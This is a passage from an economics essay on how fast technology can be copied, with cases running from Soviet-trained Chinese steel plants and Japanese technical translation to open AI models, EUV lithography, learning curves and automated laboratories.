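Price's comparison also leaves out time. The gap between the first and second discoverer is a rough guide to how long the world would have waited without the first, and it ranges from hours to decades. Gray and Bell were hours apart. Charles Darwin had worked out natural selection by about 1838, twenty years before Alfred Russel Wallace wrote to him with the same idea. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists arrived at them again around 1900. Short gaps are probably over-represented on lists of such discoveries, because a second discoverer usually counts as independent only if they haven't yet heard of the first. Mendel's 34-year gap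 is on the lists because almost nobody had read his work.

These lists also don't show how long a country far behind the frontier would need to develop the same technology on its own. Bell and Gray worked independently of each other, but both built on earlier work. They read the same journals, bought similar parts and could draw on the same telegraph industry. A working telephone exchange also required much more than the telephone described in a patent application. The record suggests only that when several well-equipped groups are working on the same problem, the one that finishes second may well have needed little from the first.

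### Open AI models

That possibility complicates the most striking recent case of fast copying. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. No lag measured for a physical technology is nearly as short.

The figure probably understates the followers' lag somewhat. It compares published models, and a closed developer may have used its model internally for months before releasing it. Test scores are also easier to match than usefulness in daily work, especially for a developer that trains with the tests in mind. Even if the true lag were three times as long, it would be only a year.

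AI models are unusually easy to copy. Researchers have published most of the basic methods, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Staff move between companies and take their know-how with them. Anyone with an account can put millions of questions to a closed model and train a new one on the answers, a technique called distillation. Most developers use similar chips and the same free software, so a method that works in one data centre usually works in another. Chinese developers have had less access to the best chips, which makes their short lag more impressive. A language model also needs far less adapting to local conditions than a cement works does. The developers who keep up are also skilled research teams, much more like Mansfield's rival companies than like a country starting with few engineers.

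It is also unclear how much of this is copying. Preparing and training a large model takes months, so a team that matches a rival four months after the rival's release must often have started before it, working from older published ideas. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept both its full reasoning and the training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming, along with a paper explaining how it was trained. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had used outputs from its models. The dates are consistent with DeepSeek having learned from those outputs, having learned only that such a model was possible, or having already been developing a similar method.

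Most of the better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Dated records of experiments would show whether a follower had started down a path before the leader's release. Query logs could show whether someone had collected a model's answers on a large scale, and a new model that repeated another's odd mistakes would be a strong sign of distillation. Spending records would help too, since a copier should have paid for far fewer failed experiments than an inventor. Outsiders could also track the lag when closed developers hide more of their models' reasoning or restrict who can use them. It should grow if the open developers were copying from those models' outputs, and stay near four months if they were mostly working in parallel.

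## What happens when the original developers are absent

In July 1960 the Soviet Union recalled its experts from China and stopped sending machinery, although much of the heavy industry it had promised to help build was unfinished. Some steel plants had received Soviet machines and about three years of Soviet training. Others had the machines but no training, and the rest had neither. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows all of these plants for four decades, and is the closest thing to an experiment on copying technology without the people who know it.

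### Machines with and without teachers

The plants belonged to the 156 Projects, a programme to reproduce whole Soviet factories in China. The final number of projects was 139, and together they cost the equivalent of about 46 per cent of China's 1949 GDP. Nearly half the money went into steel, where 304 new plants were to duplicate 14 Soviet ones. Each plant was due to receive modern machinery, blueprints and a team of experts. The experts taught technicians to run the machines, supervisors to plan work and control quality, and engineers everything from chemistry to production methods.

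Nearly all of this help arrived late, so the plants started up with old Chinese equipment. When the Soviet Union pulled out, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received nothing.

Giorcelli and Li argue that luck decided which of the three groups each plant fell into. If officials had sent the experts to the most promising plants, comparing the groups would tell us little. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, for example, were each meant to have a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The experts set out late because their translators were slow to learn Chinese. The experts trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. Chinese officials couldn't easily redirect the help, because each machine fitted one design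 and each translator knew the vocabulary of one project.

The data support this account. In the year before the help was due, the three groups had similar output, productivity and staff, and their output had followed the same trend for five years. Giorcelli and Li also found no sign that the government later used supplies, loans or better-connected officials to favour the plants that had received Soviet help. Some hidden difference could remain, especially as the 304 plants were in only 20 industrial clusters. This is still much better evidence than a comparison of whole countries, which differ in far more ways.

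Gardner Clark, an American steel industry specialist, described the three copies of the Volgograd plant in the early 1960s. Baotou was a modern complex that made high-quality steel. Tangshan had the same furnaces, but its workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of what they made. Taiyuan looked new from a distance but still ran equipment typical of the 1930s.

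For the first two years, plants with only Soviet machines produced no more steel than plants with no Soviet help. By the seventh year they produced 12 per cent more, but this lead then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after twenty years. Training raised output by a further 8 per cent within two years, 19 per cent within twenty and 49 per cent within forty. The groups used similar amounts of labour, coke and iron, so most of this gain came from higher productivity. A 49 per cent gain over forty years is about 1 percentage point of extra growth a year.

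Some of the training produced results quickly. Soviet experts taught a way of sampling molten iron that cut the time to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while still making it. They also taught staff to do preventive maintenance on furnaces.

The longer-lasting benefit of training was that plants could adopt later technologies without their Soviet teachers. By the late 1960s, continuous casting, in which molten steel solidifies as it moves through the machine, had made the Soviet equipment obsolete. Although China had very little contact with foreign industry at the time, the trained plants adopted continuous casting and developed their own version of another new process, which blows oxygen through molten iron. Plants that received Soviet machines but no training were no more likely to do either than plants with no Soviet help. Years of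 running their own furnaces did not make up for the missing training.

This strongly supports the view that know-how limits copying, but it doesn't isolate tacit know-how. Much of what the experts taught, such as chemistry and planning methods, was already in textbooks, so the result may reflect good teaching in a country with few engineers as much as skills that nobody can write down. The plants also had unusually few alternatives, because a Western embargo lasted until at least 1978 and a plant that had lost its Soviet trainers couldn't hire German or Japanese ones instead. And because no plant received training without machines, we can't tell from the study what teachers would have achieved with the old equipment.

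### Foreign workers in Soviet Karelia

Thirty years earlier, the Soviet Union had itself been learning from foreigners. Between 1931 and 1933, more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish descent moved to Soviet Karelia, on the Finnish border, to modernise its wood-processing industry and train skilled foremen. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) compares the enterprises that the migrants joined with similar ones that had no migrants, including those in the neighbouring Northern Region, which also specialised in wood.

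Output per worker was equally stagnant in both groups of enterprises during the 1920s. After the North Americans arrived, it rose by about 60 per cent in the enterprises they joined, relative to the others. The gain lasted until at least 1938, when the data end, even though the foreign workers had by then gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges. Markevich and Santavirta also compared places using the secret police's restrictions on where foreigners could settle, which seem to have been unrelated to other influences on productivity. The estimated effect was even larger in this comparison.

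The gains were greater where local workers were already more skilled and where they shared a language with the newcomers. Many people in the region spoke Karelian, which is close to Finnish. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, since a foreman can teach more to someone who knows the trade and understands what he says. But Markevich and Santavirta can't separate the effect of training from that of new equipment and better supervision, so their 60 per cent figure isn't comparable with the effect of training alone in the Chinese steel plants.

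The teachers did not have to be the original developers in either case. The North Americans had used Western methods of working with wood but had not invented them. The Soviet experts had to learn how to run the newest blast furnaces before they left for China, because hardly any Soviet factories had them. They taught supervisors methods that came partly from American "scientific management", which Soviet planners had adopted in the early 1930s. People can therefore teach know-how they learned from others, which makes it easier to obtain than if only the inventors could teach it.

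### Patents without the inventors

Before the First World War, German companies dominated the production of synthetic dyes and many other chemicals. During the war, the United States passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the government take over German-owned patents and license them to American firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied the results in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012). They sorted nearly 130,000 chemical patents into narrow fields and compared the fields where American firms had licensed German patents with those where they had not.

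American inventors went on to patent about 20 per cent more in the licensed fields, but the increase was small for much of the 1920s and became large only about a decade after the licences. Access to the patents evidently helped, but American chemists needed years of practice with the German inventions before they could add many of their own.

A patent can establish a legal claim without including enough detail for a stranger to run a factory. In 1918 the American government built a plant in Alabama to make ammonia by a variant of the German Haber–Bosch process. American chemists could read the German patents, but the plant never worked properly.

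The ten-year delay is an imperfect measure of how long copying took, because Moser and Voena counted new inventions, and a firm may make a dye for years before it patents an improvement. Their study also understates how hard it would have been to copy the dyes using patents alone, because the inventors were not entirely absent. The American company Du Pont, for instance, recruited German dye chemists after the war.

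### Stolen documents

Spies can obtain documents that a company would never publish, such as test results and production instructions. The East German intelligence service kept a database of the information its informants sent. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used this database to measure how much information each industry received between 1970 and 1989, then compared it with changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany.

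The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the average TFP gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items, and it was greatest in industries that were already close to the West German level.

Documents can raise productivity even when nobody is available to explain them, but East Germany was unusually well prepared to use them. It had trained engineers and an old industrial tradition, and the stolen West German papers were in German. Some informants also sent samples, which engineers could compare with the papers. Even with these advantages, two decades of large-scale theft closed only a small part of the productivity gap with West Germany.

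Speed was a particular problem in electronics. In 1988 engineers at Carl Zeiss in Jena presented samples of a one-megabit memory chip, which the government celebrated. Japanese companies were already making such chips by the million, and the industry was moving on to the next generation. Better documents might have saved some time, but Jena's engineers also lacked the equipment and experience to produce the chip cheaply in large numbers.

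### Japan's technical library

The strongest evidence that writing can replace contact with the original developers comes from nineteenth-century Japan. Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024) that most of the world could not read about the new industrial technology. In 1870 more than four fifths of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. An engineer who read only Japanese or Arabic had almost no technical books to learn from.

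Japan's government set out to change this. Translators first had to coin Japanese words for unfamiliar machines and processes, and an official institute published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. By about 1890, Japanese readers had access to roughly as much technical writing as German readers had in 1870.

Juhász and her colleagues tested whether technical books in the local language helped people adopt British technology. They compared the wording of British patents with descriptions of different industries to measure how much each industry stood to gain from the technology. They then used trade data to estimate how fast productivity in each industry grew in different countries. If the books helped, the industries with the most relevant patents should have grown faster where the books were available.

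This pattern appeared in countries and colonies with access to technical books but not elsewhere. In Japan it appeared only after the government had built up its technical library. Access to foreign machines can't easily account for a change around 1890, because Japan had opened its ports to foreign trade decades earlier. Better government or cheaper transport might have helped every industry, but would not obviously have favoured those with the most relevant British patents.

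Japan also learned directly from foreigners. Its government employed hundreds of foreign experts, with the number peaking in the mid-1870s, and sent students abroad. Takeo Yamanobe, who ran the technical side of the Osaka Cotton Spinning Company, had trained in a Lancashire mill before the company opened in the early 1880s. By the time the books were widely available, some Japanese people had seen the machines running and could explain what the books meant. The study therefore shows that writing made a large difference, but not that Japan could have managed without contact.

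The most likely explanation is that books let a few experienced people reach far more learners. A foreign engineer could train the staff of one mill, while a translated manual could reach everyone in the industry who knew enough to use it. But Japan's income per head grew slowly until the post-war boom, so the technical library did not bring rapid catch-up on its own.

### A laser that nobody could build from papers

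Scientists write papers partly so that others can repeat their work, which makes them a good test of how well people can work from documents. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser, whose design a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He asked the scientists how they had learned to make their lasers work.

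None of the laboratories had succeeded using written sources alone, even when these included unpublished reports. Every successful laboratory had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who changed jobs. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had never built one was not enough. Even contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee that the new laser would work.

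Some of the missing information was simple to write down once someone knew it mattered. For example, the wires between certain components had to be short, but a scientist who had happened to use short wires might not realise this. Some scientists also withheld information from rivals, so not everything missing from the papers was tacit.

Collins later described a longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, which matters for the design of gravitational-wave detectors. Western laboratories failed to reproduce the result for about twenty years. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after Russian and Scottish scientists visited each other's laboratories.

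The age of the technology probably explains much of why trained physicists could not copy one device from papers, while Japan built whole industries with the help of books. Only a few people had ever built the laser that the British scientists were reading about. Japanese engineers were reading about machines that factories had used for decades, and many users had already found the common faults and written down how to fix them. Teece's finding that older and more widely used technologies cost less to transfer is consistent with this explanation.

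Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extend the argument to a much larger project, building nuclear weapons, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They conclude that each country had to rebuild much of the know-how for itself, and that know-how can disappear if people stop using it. If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been faster than the first. The United States took about three years from the start of its main project in 1942 to its first test. The Soviet Union took four years after 1945, despite having spies in the American project. Britain took nearly six from its 1947 decision, although some of its scientists had worked with the Americans during the war. These dates are only weak evidence for the conclusion, because the later programmes had less money and had to build their own industrial plants, but they do suggest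 that knowing something is possible, even with some documents and people to help, doesn't make a large project quick.

### Copying the most advanced chipmaking machines

China is now trying to reproduce the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which is still at the frontier of technology. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the most advanced chips need EUV light, which can print very fine lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block these sales.

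According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype chipmaking machine in early 2025. Two unnamed people familiar with the project said that former ASML engineers built it. The team included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The government had offered experts from abroad signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). The same two people said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

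The project's staff also study components that they salvage from older ASML machines or buy through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from lithography machines while a camera over each desk records them, and they get a bonus for every component they reassemble. The recordings may preserve some of what they learn, though reassembling a part is much easier than manufacturing it.

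Reuters reported that the prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, is more sceptical and calls it a nonfunctional collection of scavenged parts. Both accounts agree that the machine had made no chips. Whether it counts as working depends partly on the standard, since an EUV machine has to do many things besides produce the light.

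The former employees can supply only part of the missing know-how because, as Jacobs points out, thousands of suppliers also contributed parts and expertise to ASML's machine. The mirrors come from Zeiss, the German firm in Noah Smith's example, so a retired ASML engineer may know exactly what a mirror has to do but not how to make it. Reuters' sources said the Chinese prototype lagged behind mainly because it lacked comparable optics.

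A more recent attempt came in October 2026, when the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source. The company said the device used 90 per cent Chinese components and would be ready for the market in three to five years (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Its output was 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while ASML needed about 250 watts for commercial-scale production. The experts Jo cites doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within the next decade, and suggest that such announcements are partly meant to attract money and weaken support for export controls.

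The government wants the Shenzhen project's prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. That would be 11 years after China began its main recruitment drive in 2019. Sceptics think China will need until at least 2036 to build a machine that a chipmaker could use profitably every day, so a few test chips in 2030 would not prove them wrong. If they are right, the former ASML staff and salvaged parts may save China little time compared with the 18 years ASML took to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019.

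China has made more progress with an older type of machine. Immersion lithography shines deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, through a thin layer of water. In *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026), The Straits Times reports, citing a source, that a Shanghai company has begun mass production and plans to deliver machines to major Chinese chipmakers this year. The term "mass production" overstates the scale, since *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. ASML shipped its first immersion machines about twenty years ago. The difficulty of copying explains only part of that delay, because Chinese chipmakers could buy most of these machines from ASML and had little reason to develop their own until they feared losing access.

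### Delay and prevention

In most of these cases, the lack of experienced people delayed copying but didn't stop it. Eventually, American chemists built on the German patents and Western physicists repeated the Russian measurement. With enough money and time, a capable group can usually rediscover what the documents leave out.

But delaying a copy long enough can have the same effect as preventing it. Tangshan's furnaces gave the plant an advantage for some years, but newer equipment had made them obsolete before the plant caught up with Baotou. East German engineers copied a memory chip just as their competitors were preparing to replace it. China could have the same problem with EUV lithography, because ASML is already selling a more advanced version of the machine. Copiers narrow the gap only if they learn faster than the technology improves, so the absence of the original developers does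 the most harm in industries that change quickly.

Documents are most useful when many people have already used the technology and the readers have experience with something similar. This was true of Japanese engineers after 1890 and of the East German industries closest to the Western level. Documents are much less useful for a new device that only a few people can make work, or in a plant where hardly anyone has technical training. Translating more papers would not have helped Collins's physicists much, but translating the manuals for well-established machines could help a country whose engineers can't read them.

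Where people are needed to pass on know-how, a limited period of contact can be enough. About three years of training helped Chinese steel plants for four decades, even though they had no access to Soviet experts for most of that time. The teachers also didn't have to be the inventors, or even to have used the technology for long. The shortage of know-how therefore looks less permanent than it would if every plant needed constant help from the original developers, and an AI system might be able to replace some of these teachers if it could learn what experienced users know. But three years is a long time in a forecast of explosive growth, since an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would more than double in that time.

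## Whether trial and error can be shortened

In 1856 Henry Bessemer licensed his new steelmaking process to several British ironmasters, but the steel they made was useless. They had his design, but it had worked for him in London because he happened to use iron with very little phosphorus. Most British ore contained enough to make the steel brittle. About two decades passed before Sidney Gilchrist Thomas found a furnace lining that removed the phosphorus.

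A plant with a complete design may have to experiment for reasons other than unfamiliar materials. A layout that worked in the original building may not fit the new one. Managers have to decide who does which job and how to pay the workers. Some faults appear only after the equipment has run for months. Experienced teachers can warn a newcomer about problems they have met, but not about ones that are new to everyone.

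### French cotton mills

*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies French cotton spinning, an industry that had the machines but no settled way of organising a factory around them. Until the late eighteenth century, women spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. British inventors then developed the spinning jenny, the water frame and the mule, which spun many threads at once. These machines usually needed water power and close supervision, so spinning moved into mills. By 1806 French firms were building all three from British designs.

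Nobody could supply an equally good design for the mill. Owners had to arrange the machines so that cotton moved steadily from one to the next, carry power to every floor, and keep the vibrations from shaking the walls apart. Cotton dust burns easily, so lighting the building was dangerous. Owners also could not easily pay a fixed sum for each piece of work, as home spinners had been paid, because a mill worker's output depended on everyone else on the line.

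British owners were still working out the answers themselves and didn't start writing manuals until the 1830s. Britain also banned skilled workers from emigrating. And British answers didn't always suit France, where plentiful water power let owners build in the countryside with fewer floors, which reduced the risk of fire.

The economists compared revenue per worker, adjusted for prices, in a government survey of 340 spinning mills in 1806 and a census of 528 from around 1840. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile, which did better than nine mills in ten, produced 8.7 times as much per worker as a mill at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Output per worker had nearly quadrupled at the 10th percentile but risen by about 40 per cent at the 90th.

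The iron and paper industries also adopted new British technology in these decades, such as coal in place of charcoal and a machine that formed sheets of paper. But they had worked in plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into their existing buildings. Their productivity rose too, and the best plants gained about as much as the worst. Cotton spinning was the only one of the three industries where most of the productivity growth came from the disappearance of very unproductive plants.

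Juhász and colleagues conclude that cotton spinners were learning how to organise a factory more than how to run the machines. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years produced about 58 per cent more per worker than older ones, although older mills should have done better if practice with the machines had mattered most. Newer machines didn't account for the difference, which had disappeared by 1840. A new owner could copy the best layout nearby, while an older mill was stuck with its building. Only 5 per cent of the 1806 mills were still running around 1840, compared with 38 per cent of the ironworks.

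Surviving floor plans for 59 mills fit this explanation. Before 1820, owners built mills with up to seven floors, in shapes that ranged from square to ten times as long as wide. Later mills mostly had about three floors and were roughly twice as long as wide. In 1806, mills close to one of the country's best tended to be more productive, which suggests that owners learned from their neighbours. This link had largely faded by 1840.

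The evidence is indirect, because the surveys didn't record how owners organised their workers. The data cover only two dates and three industries, so something else peculiar to cotton could also have played a part. The economists tested many alternative explanations, including wartime disruption and differences between regions. When they compared mills within the same region, the pattern weakened but did not disappear.

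The top mills' modest gains suggest that some French owners were already using good methods in 1806. It then took much of the next 34 years for other people to learn those methods and for bad mills to close. Someone who could have compared all 340 mills might have shortened this process considerably, but that would not have rescued an owner who had already put his money into the wrong building.

### Learning curves and the Liberty ships

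Costs often keep falling long after a factory has settled on a layout. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, on which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, the cost of unit number *n* is

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*^(−*b*)

where *b* sets how fast the cost falls. For a fall of 20 per cent with each doubling, *b* is about 0.32. Suppose a shipyard's first ship takes a million hours of work. The second then takes 800,000 hours, the fourth 640,000 and the eighth 512,000. The hundredth takes about 227,000. Going from 100 ships to 200 brings the same 20 per cent saving as going from one to two, but the yard has to build a hundred more ships to get it.

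American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships during the Second World War. These cargo ships became the standard example of a learning curve because the yards all used the same basic design. The hours needed to build each ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent each time a yard's output doubled. Many economists assumed that the yards' equipment had stayed much the same, so they attributed the drop to experience.

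Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, checked this assumption against wartime records. The yards had kept investing in new equipment, and accounting for this changed the estimated rate of learning a good deal. Some of the apparent productivity gain also came from building lower-quality ships. Welded hulls sometimes cracked, especially in cold seas, and a count of hours per ship doesn't capture such defects.

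Some learning happens without new equipment. The Horndal steelworks in Sweden raised output per hour by about 2 per cent a year over 15 years without new investment, though this was far slower than the gains in the shipyards. Across American war production, experience seems to account for only about half of the fall in costs, and the other half came with time, regardless of how much a factory had made.

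If costs fall because of cumulative output, a country can lower them sooner by building many ships at once. But if they also fall because better equipment and methods arrive from elsewhere, a rush of production brings forward only part of the saving. A leader's lower costs are then a misleading measure of how much practice a follower needs, since the follower may be able to buy some of the equipment straight away.

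Organisations may keep what they learn for a while. Earlier studies found that the Liberty shipyards quickly lost much of their know-how, but *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) estimated a much smaller loss, possibly none. This estimate comes from a few years of intensive production, so it is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that weapons designers can lose know-how they stop using.

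### A chip plant moved with its experts

When Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the main producer of the most advanced chips, built a plant in Arizona, it had two advantages that the French mill owners lacked. It had already worked out how to make 4-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and it could send the people who made them.

The plant was still hard to build. Construction began in April 2021 with production planned for 2024, according to KTAR, an Arizona news station. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*, reports that too few people knew how to install equipment in a chip plant, and that TSMC was sending hundreds of experienced staff from Taiwan to help.

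The manufacturing process seems to have caused much less delay. The plant began making test wafers in April 2024. By September, its yield (the share of chips that work) was reportedly comparable to that of a plant in Taiwan (TrendForce, *Showing Positive Progress, TSMC's Arizona Fab Reportedly Reaches Production Yields on Par*, 2024). In October, Fortune (2024) reported that the yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan, citing someone who had heard the head of TSMC's American division give the figure in a webinar.

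TSMC's Arizona site began mass production in the last quarter of 2024, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports, and made a profit of about $514 million in 2025. The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026) quotes the company's finance chief, Wendell Huang, calling the Arizona yield "as good as" that of its main plant in Taiwan. All these yield figures come from the company or from unnamed sources, and no one has published an independent measurement.

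Roughly the first 36 months were spent building and equipping the plant, and the next six to eight getting from test wafers to mass production. A wafer of this kind typically spends about three months in production, so the engineers had time for only two or three complete passes one after another, though they could run many wafers in each pass and test single steps in between. That was enough because TSMC had already done most of the trial and error in Taiwan.

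Huang told The Korea Times that TSMC has to start its newest processes in Taiwan, where researchers and plant staff can work closely together, and can consider moving them abroad only once they are stable. Good yields in Arizona are therefore evidence that experts can carry the results of trial and error to a new place, but not that a company can develop a new process without trial and error.

The second Arizona plant should benefit from the first, but bringing it into production will not be quick. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment should start to arrive in the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC plans mass production for the second half of 2027. Even with a working plant next door, that leaves roughly a year to install and test the equipment. Huang also expects the number of construction workers to limit how fast the site can grow.

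### Where the time goes

Each round of trial and error involves deciding what to try, building or setting up the trial, running the process, and waiting for the result. AI could shorten some of these steps much more than others.

| Part of a round | How AI could shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Compare more past results and suggest better trials | Agreeing on what to try |
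| Building | Plan the work and catch mistakes before construction | Delivering parts, setting concrete, installing equipment |
| Running | Control the process more closely and run more trials side by side | The process itself, such as three months for a wafer |
| Waiting | Simulate the outcome or spot early signs of it | Wear, seasons, growth and customers' reactions |

Suppose a new plant needs eight rounds of trial and error, and each takes two months of thinking, four of building, one of running and three of waiting, for a total of 80 months. If AI made the thinking instant and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 64 months. If AI thought no faster but chose trials so well that the plant needed only four rounds, it would fall to 40. Cutting rounds saves more time than faster thinking in this example because it also removes the building, running and waiting in each round.

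Simulation can remove some rounds of trial and error when engineers understand the physics well enough. A modern mill owner could use software to test the flow of materials, the load on each floor and the effect of vibrations before building the mill. This makes the French record a poor guide to how long a similar problem would take today. Software would help less with pay, since nobody can be sure how workers will respond to a new system until it is tried, and some may resist any change. British mills took about two generations to develop efficient ways of managing their workers, longer than France took to lose its least productive mills.

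Parallel trials also reduce the number of rounds, especially if everyone shares the results. If ten shipyards on the learning curve above each built ten ships, one at a time, a yard that learned only from its own work would need about 477,000 hours for its tenth. If the yards shared every lesson, each would have the experience of 100 ships and would need about 227,000 hours. Copies of an AI system could benefit similarly from the pooling that Patel expects.

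But the first ten ships would all start at the same time, so none of the builders could use lessons from the others. If ten ships built together all have the same fault, builders also learn less from them than from ten built in succession. Pooling helps most when the yards try different things, as the French mill owners did.

Researchers can shorten some of the waiting too, even with living things. Amy Watson and colleagues, in *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding* (2018), used long days under artificial light to grow up to six generations of wheat a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. Breeders still have to test a promising variety in real fields. They can test it in a wider range of weather in a single year by planting it in many places at once, but they still have to wait for a rare drought to occur.

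Engineers use heat or heavy loads to age a component faster. This works only if the harsher conditions cause the same kind of failure as years of normal use. AI might help them choose better tests, but they would still need components that had failed in service to check whether the tests were right.

### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry out most of the work. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that it could collect data at least ten times as fast as earlier automated methods. The group was making quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. Earlier systems set up one reaction, waited for it to finish and then measured the result. The new system kept changing the mixture as it flowed through a narrow channel, and took measurements throughout. It saved time mainly by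 removing the wait, which is possible only where a sensor can follow the reaction as it happens.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated biology laboratories, reported a larger test in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's equipment tested them in six rounds. The companies reported that the best mixture cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous best result.

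This is a good example of replacing a long series of trials with a few very large ones. But human scientists with the same robots might also have found a cheaper mixture, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI. The companies also tested only one protein, people still had to prepare materials and improve the procedures, and both companies had a commercial interest in a good result.

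In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Keren Kanarik and colleagues had engineers and algorithms compete to find settings for etching a hole in a simulated chip, with an imaginary price for each trial. The algorithms rarely beat the best engineer when they started from nothing, because they wasted trials on hopeless settings. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm took over the fine adjustments, the cost of reaching the target fell by about half. A newer AI model trained on the technical literature might choose better starting points, but the researchers didn't test one.

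Fast experiments also depend on reliable measurements, because a laboratory that misreads its results can repeat the same error in later trials. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none of the materials was new.

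None of these projects had to build a factory between rounds. Robots can test thousands of mixtures in a week because each sample is tiny and cheap, and a failure damages nothing. But a mixture that works in a few millionths of a litre may behave differently in a thousand-litre tank, where heat escapes more slowly and stirring is less even. Engineers then have to run new trials with larger equipment, and can afford far fewer of them.

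## Whether institutions and incentives still bind when the know-how is available

In 1910 a cotton mill in Bombay could buy the same machines as a mill in Manchester, hire English managers to run them, and pay its workers less than a sixth as much. It should have undersold Manchester almost everywhere, but Britain still accounted for 81 per cent of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth in 1911.

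### The same machines in different countries

Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, explains this by the number of machines each worker tended. He converted spindles into equivalent looms to compare whole industries. A New England worker tended nearly six times as much machinery as an Indian worker. The table shows how this affected the cost of turning raw cotton into cloth.

| Country or region | Weekly wage | Machinery per worker (England = 1) | Cost implied by input prices (England = 1) | Cost allowing for machinery per worker (England = 1) |
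|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | $5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| France | $3.70 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Most of the advantage of low wages disappears in the last column. Outside Asia, almost every country with lower wages than England had higher costs and needed tariffs to keep English cloth out.

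Access to technology doesn't explain the difference. Lancashire supplied most of the machinery used outside North America, along with manuals and mechanics to install it. The first Indian mills even imported the stones the machines stood on. In 1895, 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers were British.

An owner with cheap labour might sensibly put more people on each machine if the machine then produced more. Clark calculated the most that this could explain. If extra workers raise a machine's output by a share *u*, the justified increase in workers per machine, relative to Britain, is at most

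*u* × (1 + *z* × British wage/local wage)

where *z* is the ratio of interest on machinery to labour costs in Britain, about 0.23. Even if *u* were 15 per cent, this would justify only 47 per cent more workers per machine in China. Chinese mills used 325 per cent more, and in 1910 they don't seem to have got any extra output per machine in return.

Inexperience doesn't explain much either. Mills in the American South were growing almost as fast as China's and recruited families from hill farms, but each worker there tended more than five times as much machinery as a worker in China. People from poor countries were also capable of the work. More than a quarter of the workers in northern American cotton mills were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian, although mills in those countries used three to six times as many workers per machine.

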